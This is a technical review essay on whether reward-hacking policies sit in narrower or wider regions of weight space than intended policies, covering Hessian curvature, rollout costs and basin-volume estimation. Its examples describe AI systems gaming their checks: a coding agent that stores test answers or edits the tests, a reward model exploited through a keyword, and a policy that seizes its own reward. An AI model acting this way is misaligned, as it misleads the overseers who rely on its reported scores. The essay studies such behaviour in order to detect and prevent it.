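# Why the basin geometry of reward-hacking policies is almost never measured

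## Reward hacking, basins and the missing comparison

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. During training, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring is flawed, this process can teach the model to exploit the flaw. Researchers have described many cases of reward hacking, but they know far less about where hacking models sit among all the settings a model could have. In particular, hardly anyone has measured whether a hacking model occupies a narrower or wider region of those settings than a model that does the task properly, though several groups have guessed.

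A policy is a model that chooses actions or, if it is a language model, writes text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they fully determine the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. A rollout's return is its total reward, and a policy's return is the average return of its rollouts.

The proxy reward is what the training code computes, such as a test result or a rating from another model. The true reward would score exactly what the designers want, but usually nobody can write it down. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it. An intended policy earns proxy reward by doing the task as the designers meant.

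In a hypothetical case, a company trains a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, to write a function that converts Roman numerals into integers. The proxy reward is 1 if all twelve tests pass and 0 otherwise. An intended policy works out the conversion rules and writes a function that applies them. A hacking policy reads the test file and writes a function with twelve stored answers, or edits the tests so that they pass whatever the function returns. Both policies have a proxy return of 1, but the hacking policy's function is useless on a thirteenth numeral. The policy is the language model and the function is its output, so the question about geometry concerns the model's weights.

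### Parameter space, flat and sharp

A policy with only two weights can be plotted as a point on a map, with one weight giving the east-west position and the other the north-south position. If the height of the ground at each point is that policy's proxy return, training is a walk uphill. The walk may end at a flat solution, which is a broad plateau where a step in any direction barely changes the height, or at a sharp solution, which is a narrow peak where the same step causes a large drop. Real policies have up to billions of weights, and their parameter space has one dimension for each weight.

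Much of the literature uses a loss, a quantity that training lowers, instead of the return. The negative of the return can serve as a loss, which turns peaks into valleys and explains the word "basin". A basin is the region around a trained policy in which a chosen objective stays within a stated tolerance. If the coding agent has a return of 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, its basin consists of the surrounding weight settings whose return is at least 0.95.

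Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, give a compact definition of sharpness for a language model answering a given prompt:

Sharp(θ) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [ L(θ + ε) − L(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ε for a change to the weights and ρ for the size of the largest change allowed. Sharpness is how much worse the worst policy within distance ρ is than the original. The coding agent's sharpness is 0.02 if its worst neighbour still passes the tests in 98% of rollouts, and 0.70 if that neighbour passes in only 30%.

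The map with two weights is misleading in one respect, because a real solution is seldom flat or sharp in every direction. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) note in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that trained networks typically have a few steep directions and a great many almost level ones. A worst-case measure of sharpness reflects the steep directions, while the volume of the basin also depends on the level ones, so a policy can look sharp by the first measure and large by the second.

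### Why anyone wants the measurement

Some training methods deliberately look for flat solutions. One of them, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), first nudges the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then works out which change would lower the loss at that worse point and applies that change to the original weights. This disfavours solutions where the loss rises steeply nearby. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues applied SAM to the reinforcement learning of language models, by their account for the first time. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few routes, and they wanted to keep more of the rare correct ones rather than address hacking.

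If hacks are sharp, a method of this kind should steer training away from them without anyone having to spot the hack or repair the reward, but if they are flat, it could steer training towards them. The mathematics of *Flat-RLVR* leaves both possibilities open. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the gap in probability between common and rare correct answers grows no faster than in ordinary training. But "correct" here means that the verifier, the program that checks the answer, gave a reward of 1. An answer that fools the verifier is correct by that definition, so the result applies to rare hacks as well as rare honest solutions.

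### The conjecture that hacks are sharp

The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* states this view most plainly and proposes a change to the usual way of training language models on human preferences. The proposal starts from the intuition that writing well depends on the whole pattern of a policy's word choices, so slightly changing how often it uses a few words should not greatly change the score. If it does, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward.

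The post's worked example uses a reward model that rates the sentiment of a text from about −0.5 to 0.5 but gives 1.0, about twice the highest sentiment score, to any text containing the word "Nietzsche". Policies trained in the ordinary way used the word in 85% of their texts, compared with 26% for policies trained with the new algorithm, which penalises words that raise the reward by an unusual amount. In the comments, the author describes a more extreme case, in which a policy needs five exact actions in a row to seize control of its own reward and loses almost all of that reward if the fifth action changes.

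Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often corresponds to sharp optima, but concede that preferring flat optima could favour wrong ones. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare hacking in image generators to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to a picture produce large changes in a model's output. They trained an image generator against one reward model and tracked how steeply the reward fell when they slightly altered the generated images. The steeper the fall, the lower the images scored with two other models of human preference (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67).

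*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) argues that its training method, evolution strategies, makes reward hacking harder. The method computes no gradients. In each round it makes perturbed versions of a model (30 in the main experiments) by adding random noise to the weights, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the versions that did well. It therefore improves the average score of many policies with nearby weights. The paper's reason for expecting less hacking is that a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions around it.

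Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from training a language model with seven billion weights to give short answers, rewarding only brevity. Standard reinforcement learning, with little or no penalty for drifting away from the original model, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies reached comparable reward with no such penalty and did not hack. This is a result about behaviour, however. Qiu and colleagues also offer a second explanation, that ordinary reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word and so gives a policy more chances to find a symbol that earns reward. The experiment does not separate that explanation from the one about neighbouring solutions.

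These arguments also concern different spaces. Kim and Sim measured sharpness by changing the image. The "Nietzsche" argument is about changing the probabilities of words, and the five-action argument is about changing a sequence of actions. A basin in parameter space is about changing weights. The forum post calls the step from policies to parameters "not obvious", because the relation between the two is so complicated that a cliff in one may not show up in the other. The five-action case shows why. The plan allows no mistakes, but if a network chooses each of the five actions with probability 0.999, a small change to its weights might lower that to 0.998, and its return would hardly move.

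### The doubts

One commenter on the post offered a supporting analogy, a mathematics exam. A tired student who does the sums gets 60% instead of 80%, while a tired student who cheats gets caught and scores nothing. But the same commenter thought the contrast would fade for a cheat skilled enough to recover from mistakes, and gave the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. A good landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000, and ejecting safely over the sea scores 0. Landing is a sharp plan for a pilot who needs ten seconds to react, but a forgiving one for a pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second and so has time to correct mistakes. Sharpness here depends on the pilot's skill, and because the designers want the pilot to land, the intended behaviour can be the sharp one.

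Another commenter doubted that only undesired plans are difficult and precise. Some good plans, the commenter argued, are complicated and unreliable because no simple ones exist, while some ways of seizing the reward are simple and robust. The commenter suspected that pushing hard for robustness might produce a hack with built-in error correction. The post's author replied that a plan's simplicity is different from a policy's flatness. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open how often hacks are sharp.

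In a forum discussion of the work of Qiu and colleagues, one sceptic argued that a difference in hacking would be surprising, because evolution strategies and ordinary reinforcement learning both estimate the direction in which average reward rises. That holds when the noise is very small. With larger noise, as the discussion later recognised, evolution strategies climb a smoothed version of the reward landscape, in which a narrow peak counts for less than a plateau of the same height.

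A high reward can make up for a narrow basin, though. Another participant imagined a thousand perturbed copies of the policy, of which one hacks and scores 100 while the rest score 1. Under the normalisation that Qiu and colleagues use, the hacking copy gets a weight of about 32 in the next update and each of the others gets about −0.03, so the policy would move almost straight towards the hack.

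The sceptic's remaining objection is that hacking is a category designers apply from outside. The proxy reward doesn't distinguish the coding agent's stored answers from an honest conversion function, since both earn 1, so the sceptic sees no reason why a quantity as simple as sensitivity to weight changes should track the difference. On this view hacks have no characteristic geometry, and some will be sharp and others flat. Almost nobody in these exchanges defends the stronger claim that hacks are generally flat, but the weaker claim is enough to make flatness-seeking training an unreliable protection.

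One participant proposed adding random noise of increasing size to the weights of a policy that hacks, plotting its reward against the size of the noise, and comparing the curve with curves taken elsewhere. If hacks are brittle, their curve should drop at smaller noise sizes.

### What is missing

The literature lacks a direct comparison of the basins of hacking and intended policies at similar return. Ideally, the comparison would use matched pairs of policies that are alike in architecture, training and return, but only one of which hacks. Measuring both basins in the same way, over many pairs and several tasks, would show whether one kind of policy has the wider basin.

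The policies being compared need matching returns because a taller hill can have steeper sides without being any narrower. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* includes a small curvature test that has this problem. Its hacking policies collected an extra point each time they repeated the bonus word, with no upper limit, so they earned much more than the comparison policies. Training has to match as well, or a difference in flatness might come from the training recipe rather than from hacking.

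Huang and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison, in a toy boat race. The proxy reward is given for entering certain tiles in the clockwise direction, and an agent can collect it indefinitely by stepping on and off a single tile. Starting from ten policies that raced properly, they moved the weights along nearly flat directions, chosen to preserve the proxy return while changing the behaviour as much as possible. Three of the ten ended up hacking. An intended policy and a hacking one can therefore lie in the same connected region of nearly constant proxy return, which counts against the view of hacks as isolated, narrow peaks. The result does not show how wide the region is around each policy.

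The comparison may be rare for four main reasons. Estimating curvature and volume takes a lot of compute for large networks, and even more when each evaluation of the objective requires new rollouts. Researchers seldom have both a hacking policy and an intended policy with similar training and similar return. Someone also has to decide which rollouts count as hacking, because the proxy reward doesn't identify them. Finally, researchers may have more to gain from reporting or preventing hacking than from studying the region of weight space around a hacking policy. A few partial measurements exist in small networks and in language models, so these explanations can be tested.

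## Curvature: what the Hessian shows and what it costs for a policy

Computing curvature is now practical for the ordinary training loss of a large language model, so the most familiar explanation for the missing comparison, that curvature takes too much compute, no longer holds for that loss. Curvature is harder to compute for a policy's return, because measuring the return requires rollouts, and there is also some doubt about what a curvature measurement would mean.

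### What the Hessian contains

A first derivative gives the slope of the loss along one weight, and second derivatives give the rate at which slopes change. The Hessian, written H, is the table of all second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. At the bottom of a basin every slope is zero, so a small change ε to the weights gives

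L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ½ εᵀHε

where εᵀHε is the curvature in the direction of ε multiplied by the squared length of ε.

Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. If the Hessian of a network with two weights has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.02, a step of length 0.1 along the first eigenvector raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along the second raises it by 0.0001.

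Three summaries of the eigenvalues are common. The largest eigenvalue, here 100, determines the worst-case rise in loss, which is about ½ρ² times that eigenvalue within a small distance ρ. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues and here equals 100.02, determines the average rise, which is about ½ρ² times the trace when every weight receives random noise with standard deviation ρ. The spectrum is the whole set of eigenvalues, usually plotted as a histogram. It can distinguish a network with one steep direction from a network with a thousand equally steep directions, even though both have the same largest eigenvalue.

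### How to avoid building the matrix

A model with 32 billion weights has a Hessian with about 10²¹ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill four billion terabytes. Researchers therefore work only with products of the form Hv, where v is a direction in parameter space. The product is the rate at which the gradient, the list of all the slopes, changes as the weights move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / 2h

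Here h is a small step size. The calculation takes two gradients, of the kind training already computes, and produces a list with one number per weight.

A few such products are enough to estimate the simpler summaries. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀHv over many draws approaches the trace. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H finds the largest eigenvalue, because each multiplication stretches the vector most along the steepest direction. In the example with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.02, if a vector starts with equal components in both directions, its component in the steep direction is 5,000 times the other after one multiplication.

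A method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum:

1. Draw a random direction and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by H. Remove from the result whatever lies along the directions already kept, then scale the remainder to length 1 and keep it as the next direction.
3. Repeat this step, say, 100 times. Each round yields two numbers: how much of the product lay along the current direction, and how long the remainder was.
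4. Arrange these numbers in a matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns and compute its eigenvalues, which a laptop can do at once. They approximate the eigenvalues of H, and the small matrix also shows how much weight each one should have in the histogram.
5. Start again from several other random directions and average the histograms.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, applied this method to image classifiers with more than ten million weights, using 90 steps per starting direction. They checked it with ten starting directions on a network of 15,910 weights, which was small enough for an exact calculation. The area under each curve is about 1, and the area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012.

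### Is the matrix too big for large models?

As recently as January 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* called direct measurement of Hessian sharpness in large language models "prohibitive". It proposed a substitute that needs less computation, measuring curvature along the direction of a training update in fewer than ten forward passes, and applied it to models with up to seven billion weights.

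Curvature can be measured even in models so large that their weights have to be divided among several graphics processors (GPUs). The method in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) shifts each portion of the weights on the GPU that holds it, so a Hessian-vector product takes little more than two ordinary gradient computations. For a model with 32 billion weights on eight GPUs, one product took about 22 seconds on a batch of 80 text sequences, compared with about 90 seconds on a batch of 32 for an earlier method.

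At that speed, ten starting directions with 100 steps each take 10 × 100 × 22 = 22,000 seconds, or about six hours. Measuring both members of a matched pair would take about twelve hours, which a group that can afford to train a model of this size with reinforcement learning can also afford.

Memory is a tighter limit than time. Each direction kept by the Lanczos method has one number per weight, so at two bytes per number, 100 directions for the 32-billion-weight model take up 6.4 terabytes. That is too much for eight GPUs but fits on a set of disks. If the program discards old directions instead, rounding errors can produce false copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Finding only the largest eigenvalue avoids the storage problem.

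Granziol and Juarev's largest run, on an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, used only ten Lanczos steps and sequences of only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it did not keep the full set of directions. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, point out that runs of 10 to 20 steps resolve the tails of the spectrum poorly. Their own runs use many more steps and cover six orders of magnitude of curvature, but on a model with 150 million weights. The 120-billion-weight spectrum therefore shows that the calculation can run at that size, but it would be weak evidence in a comparison of two policies.

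The calculation can also go wrong. In a model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev found clear large eigenvalues when the step size h was between 0.0001 and 0.001. When h was ten times smaller or larger than that range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A popular shortcut that ignores interactions between layers was also inaccurate. In a model with 600 million weights, its error averaged 94% of the size of the true product, and in a larger model they had fine-tuned on code, its results pointed in directions almost unrelated to the correct ones.

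Researchers do use these tools when curvature bears on their question. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared variants of LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training small added matrices. It found that three variants had much larger top Hessian eigenvalues than the standard version, which explained why those variants worked best with smaller training steps. The Hessian's size therefore no longer explains why nobody has compared the curvature of hacking policies with that of intended ones.

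### The curvature of a return

These studies of language models measured the loss on fixed text. The same text can be reused for every setting of the weights, so only the model's predictions change. A policy produces its own data, so changing its weights also changes which rollouts occur.

Let p(τ) be the probability that a policy produces the rollout τ, and R(τ) the return of that rollout. The policy's return J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible rollouts. The weights affect J only through p, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Differentiating twice therefore gives

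∇²J = E[ R (∇log p ∇log pᵀ + ∇²log p) ]

where E stands for the average over the policy's rollouts. Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, use a version of this formula for rewards that count for less the later they arrive. Kim and colleagues derive the same two terms for GRPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning of language models.

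The formula can use the same set of rollouts from the unchanged policy for every Hessian-vector product, but its estimates are noisy. For example, a policy might make 1,000 choices per rollout between two equally likely words, with a single weight controlling the odds of every choice. If the reward is always 1, the true curvature is zero. The formula's first term averages 250 and its second is −250, but the first has a standard deviation of about 350 across rollouts. After 10,000 rollouts, the estimate still has a standard error of about 3.5.

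Subtracting the average reward from R leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes the noise in this example. It helps less when rewards vary. If half the rollouts earn 1 and half earn 0 for reasons unrelated to the weight, the noise is still half as large as before.

Sun and colleagues reduce the noise further by pairing each reward only with the choices made before it, so the bound on the size of their estimate no longer grows with the length of the rollout. *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same pairing. The pairing helps when rewards arrive throughout a task, but it does little for a coding agent whose only reward arrives when the tests run, because every choice comes before that reward. Sun and colleagues tried their algorithm on CartPole, a small simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

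*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the curvature of a policy's return on a given prompt cannot exceed a constant times the variance of the reward. A policy that succeeds half the time has a reward variance of 0.25, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, so its upper limit on curvature is about 25 times lower. This is another reason to match returns before comparing sharpness. A policy with a perfect return has zero reward variance, so its return has no curvature at its exact weights, whether or not the policy hacks. Both coding agents in the earlier example have a return of 1, so the Hessian of the return is zero for both, and only larger changes to the weights could reveal a difference between them.

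### Rollouts at nearby weights

To measure the effect of a larger change, one alters the weights, runs the altered policy and compares its return with the original's. Smaller differences take more rollouts to detect.

If each rollout either succeeds or fails, and the original policy succeeds about half the time, the variance of one result is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n rollouts from each policy, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is about √(0.5/n). Detecting a drop of 0.01 at two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.005, or about 20,000 rollouts per policy. A curve with five noise sizes and ten random directions for each needs 50 altered policies and about a million rollouts. If only the average over directions matters, the 20,000 rollouts at each noise size can be split across the ten directions, which reduces the total to little more than 100,000.

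Larger differences take far fewer rollouts to detect. About 200 per policy are enough to detect a drop from 0.5 to 0.4. Small differences are also easier to detect near a perfect score, where results vary less, so distinguishing 0.99 from 0.98 takes about 1,200. If hacks sat on peaks as narrow as some of the conjectures suggest, a modest experiment could reveal it. The compute needed for rollouts is a good reason to forgo fine measurements on long tasks, but not rough measurements on short ones.

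Shared random seeds further reduce the number of rollouts needed. Both policies receive the same prompts and choose their words using the same random numbers, so chance affects both in similar ways and partly cancels in the difference. In *Cord* (2026), which deals with a different kind of language model, the variance falls by twice the part that comes from the shared randomness. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this technique reached the same conclusions about language models with up to 75% fewer samples. That reduction would cut the 20,000 rollouts to 5,000. The benefit probably shrinks in long rollouts, because once the two policies choose different words, they face different situations and the shared random numbers do less to keep their outcomes similar.

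Reusing the original policy's rollouts could save more compute. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each old rollout's reward by the rollout's probability under the altered policy divided by its probability under the original. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but for a language model this ratio is a product with one factor for every token, so small changes in token probabilities accumulate.

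Suppose that a change to the weights makes each token's factor in the ratio either 1.01 or 0.99, with equal chances. After 1,000 tokens, 20,000 old rollouts are worth about 18,000 new ones. If the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, the old rollouts are worth about one. This number is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses to detect when a few samples dominate an estimate. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the ratio grows exponentially with the length of the text, which makes the plain method impractical.

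Importance sampling works for very small changes to the weights. A calculation in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) relates the variance of the ratios to the squared distance between the two policies' weights, so the variance vanishes as the policies converge. But at such distances the Hessian already gives the answer. Many training algorithms correct each token by its own factor alone. This keeps the variance low but, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, ignores how the earlier tokens have changed. Some of the resulting bias is acceptable in training, but not when measuring a drop of 0.01.

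In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the return around trained agents with small networks in 27 environments, including control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They moved each agent's weights along two random directions, usually on a 31-by-31 grid, and ran the agent for at least 200,000 environment steps at each point (a step is one action and the response to it). A single plot on the usual grid therefore took more than 190 million steps, because every point needed a fresh evaluation.

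The paper reports one or two million steps per point for Atari games with rare rewards, although its list of settings gives 200,000 for two of these games. The plot for Solaris took about 16.6 billion steps, and its standard error still averaged 21% of the mean return. The standard error averaged 65% in Montezuma's Revenge, one of the two games listed at 200,000 steps, and was below 1% in CartPole.

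Sullivan and colleagues also moved the weights in the direction that raises the return fastest. They often found cliffs there, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. The return changed much more gently in random directions, so a basin test that uses only random noise could miss the steepest drops. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment, and the most extreme were in easy ones such as CartPole. They are evidently common in reinforcement learning, so a cliff alone is not evidence of a hack. Researchers with small networks have also been able to estimate a policy's Hessian since 2022, using software that Sullivan and colleagues released.

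### Which return to differentiate

A hacking policy has both a proxy return and a true return, and its basin can look quite different depending on which one a researcher measures. The conjecture that hacks are narrow peaks is about the proxy return. The coding agent with twelve stored answers scores close to zero on the true return, and so do most of its neighbours, so its basin would look very flat by that measure.

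A policy at a peak of the proxy return may be on a slope of the true return. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that, away from a minimum of the loss, worst-case sharpness within a small distance mostly reflects the slope. Sharpness measured on the true return would then describe steepness for this policy but curvature for a policy at a peak of the true return.

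Language models add a third candidate because their training often includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of a fixed reference model. As *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) explains, the reference is usually the model from which reinforcement learning started, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting too far from it. The penalty also adds its own curvature to the loss. Suppose the loss based on proxy return has a curvature of 3 around a hacking policy and 1 around an intended one, so the hack is three times as sharp. If the penalty adds 5 to each, the curvatures become 8 and 6, and the hack is only a third sharper.

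Rewards for randomness have a similar effect. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which such rewards smoothed the landscape and reduced the number of local optima. The proxy return without penalties or bonuses is the best main choice for testing the conjecture, because hacking exploits it. The objective with the penalty is the right one for predicting where a particular training run will settle.

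### The rescaling objection

Even with the objective settled, sharpness depends on which weights a network uses to produce its behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about networks of rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the Hessian but not the network's output.

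Rescaling a network's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing its output. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by a, applies the rectified linear unit and multiplies the result by b. If the input is 1 and the desired output is 1, the squared-error loss is (ab − 1)² for positive a, and any positive a and b whose product is 1 are a perfect solution. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at such a solution is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 when a = 1 and b = 1 but about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The second network appears 50 times as sharp, although both give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large in networks with one hidden layer. They also show that, under a simple definition of basin volume, every solution's basin has infinite volume.

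The objection also applies to policies, since two policies with identical rollouts could have very different Hessians. It matters less for a matched pair that starts from the same weights and goes through similar training, because ordinary training wouldn't rescale one of them by a factor of ten. But a single eigenvalue still can't be read as a property of the policy's behaviour.

One response is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues examine in detail, allows large weights to move further than small ones. In the example, this means multiplying each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the corresponding weight, which makes the largest eigenvalue 4 for both networks. Sullivan and colleagues similarly scaled each part of a random direction to match the weights it would change.

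Another reply is to measure distance by how much the network's output changes. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. This is attractive for policies because it expresses a change in weights as a change in behaviour.

Neither reply removes every ambiguity. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that, once a classifier gets all its training examples right, scaling up its outputs raises its confidence and lowers its adaptive sharpness without changing its answers. Reinforcement learning often raises a policy's confidence in its choices, so a policy that trained for longer could look flatter for this reason alone. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*,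 add that rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function, so a measure that is immune to rescaling can still be unsound.

### Does sharpness predict generalization?

The conjecture about hacks borrows from an older idea that flat solutions generalize better in supervised learning, where models learn from examples with known answers. Generalizing better means losing less accuracy on new examples. Stored answers that fail on a thirteenth numeral look like a failure to generalize, so if sharpness exposed such failures in ordinary networks, it might expose hacks too.

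The evidence on whether sharpness predicts generalization is mixed. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on modern image and language models. Among 56 image classifiers trained from scratch, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across the whole study, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

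Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found a similar pattern using sharpness measures that are robust to rescaling the weights. They trained image classifiers with and without common methods for improving generalization, including SAM, which seeks flat minima. The models trained with these methods were often sharper but still generalized better. The researchers' explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. If so, a correct but intricate solution can be sharper than a crude one. For example, a working Roman-numeral converter might be sharper than a list of twelve answers.

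Cheng and colleagues are more favourable to the older idea, provided that sharpness is considered together with complexity. They measured both in trained networks and compared pairs in which one network was both flatter and simpler than the other. If the two factors explain generalization, that network should have the smaller gap between training and test loss. With suitable measures, this held across a broad range of architectures and training methods, though some settings remained unexplained.

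Theorists still lean towards the view that flat minima generalize better. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, calls the relationship subtle but concludes that the study of training dynamics supports this view. All this is weak support for the conjecture about hacks, because supervised studies compare the same loss on old and new examples, whereas hacking involves two different rewards. A hack such as editing the tests can work as well on new problems as on old ones, and so generalize perfectly by the proxy reward.

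Ackermann and colleagues show formally that a flat return in parameter space implies a policy that tolerates small changes to its actions. Their wider argument assumes that the proxy reward varies smoothly with those actions, which is not true of many tasks. When the reward comes from a test suite, for example, one wrong character can turn a pass into a failure.

Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness over larger changes to the weights often explained generalization much better than curvature at a point, and that the size of the change usually mattered far more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Both findings matter for measuring policies, where only the larger changes require fresh rollouts.

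They also distinguish between penalising a quantity during training and using it to tell good models from bad ones afterwards. The penalty may improve a model even if the quantity does not separate good models from bad ones after training. So if a method that favours flat solutions reduces hacking, it may do so for some other reason, and the finished policies still need to be measured.

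## Volume and the local learning coefficient: what they show and what they cost

Volume measures how much of parameter space hacking policies occupy better than curvature does, because it reflects the flat directions as well as the steep ones. Estimating volume takes little compute when the basin is defined on stored text, but the estimates depend so heavily on the method's settings that a difference between two policies is hard to interpret.

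Suppose two policies have two weights each and the tolerance is a 0.02 rise in loss. The first policy's Hessian has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, and the second's has eigenvalues of 4 and 4. The first basin extends 0.02 from the policy in the steep direction and 2 in the flat one, so it is a thin ellipse with an area of about 0.126. The second basin is a circle of radius 0.1 with an area of about 0.031. The first policy's largest eigenvalue is 25 times the second's, yet its basin has four times the area.

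The volume of any bowl-shaped basin is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of all the eigenvalues. Halving the smallest eigenvalue therefore enlarges the basin as much as halving the largest, although it barely changes the trace. If any eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume. A large network has many near-zero eigenvalues, which are hard to measure accurately, so researchers usually estimate the volume by searching for the edge of the basin instead.

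Much of the interest in volume comes from the volume hypothesis, the idea that training tends to end in large basins because they take up more of the weight space. If it is right, and hacks have larger basins than intended policies with the same return, training should find hacks more often. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient training with random sampling of weights that fit the training data. Gradient training generalized better, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume therefore seems to explain only part of what training finds, and a larger part when there is more training data.

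### Searching for the edge of a basin

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, refined a method from 2020 that works as follows:

1. Choose a cost, such as the rise in loss, and a threshold for it.
2. Draw a random direction in parameter space, with all directions equally likely.
3. Find the distance r at which the cost reaches the threshold, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
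4. Raise r to the power n, where n is the number of weights, because the volume of an n-dimensional ball grows as rⁿ.
5. Repeat for, say, 100 directions, average the values of rⁿ and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

The method counts only points it can reach from the trained network in a straight line without crossing the threshold, so it leaves out valleys that bend away.

The average is correct in expectation, but for a large network almost every estimate is too low by millions of orders of magnitude. The reason can be seen even in the thin ellipse, where the average r² is 0.04. Half of all directions give less than 0.0008, one-fiftieth of the average, and only the 6% of directions closest to the long axis give more than the average.

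In a model with millions of weights, a random direction has a small component along every axis, including the steep ones, so it reaches the threshold early. Scherlis and Belrose show that in a high-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance to the edge in a random direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, whereas the volume depends on their geometric mean. Suppose a basin in 31 million dimensions has a half-width of 10 along half of its axes and 1 along the rest. The geometric mean of the half-widths is 3.16, but nearly every random direction gives a distance of about 1.41. Volume scales with the 31-millionth power of these lengths, so the estimate is too low by about 11 million orders of magnitude. Sampling more directions hardly helps, because nearly all of them give the same distance.

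Physicists have the same problem in far fewer dimensions. In *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) tried to measure the volume of a 64-dimensional cube by scattering 100,000 random points in balls of various sizes around its centre. Their best estimate would have been about 50% off, even though a cube is a regular shape and they knew its centre.

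Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall by preconditioning. They stretch the random directions so that more of them point along the flat parts of the basin, then correct the average for the stretching. If the basin is an exact ellipsoid and the stretch matches its shape, every direction gives the exact volume. For large networks, they base the stretch on the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. In a network of 4,810 weights, this worked much better than using the full Hessian, which to their surprise hardly improved on unstretched directions.

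The result is still best read as a lower bound. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so an overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is practically impossible, but underestimates by millions of orders of magnitude are normal. When choosing between preconditioners for one network, the higher estimate is therefore the more accurate. Comparing two networks is harder, because two lower bounds do not show which basin is larger. A hacking policy may have the higher bound only because the preconditioner suits its basin better. Scherlis and Belrose recognise this risk and also report their estimates without preconditioning.

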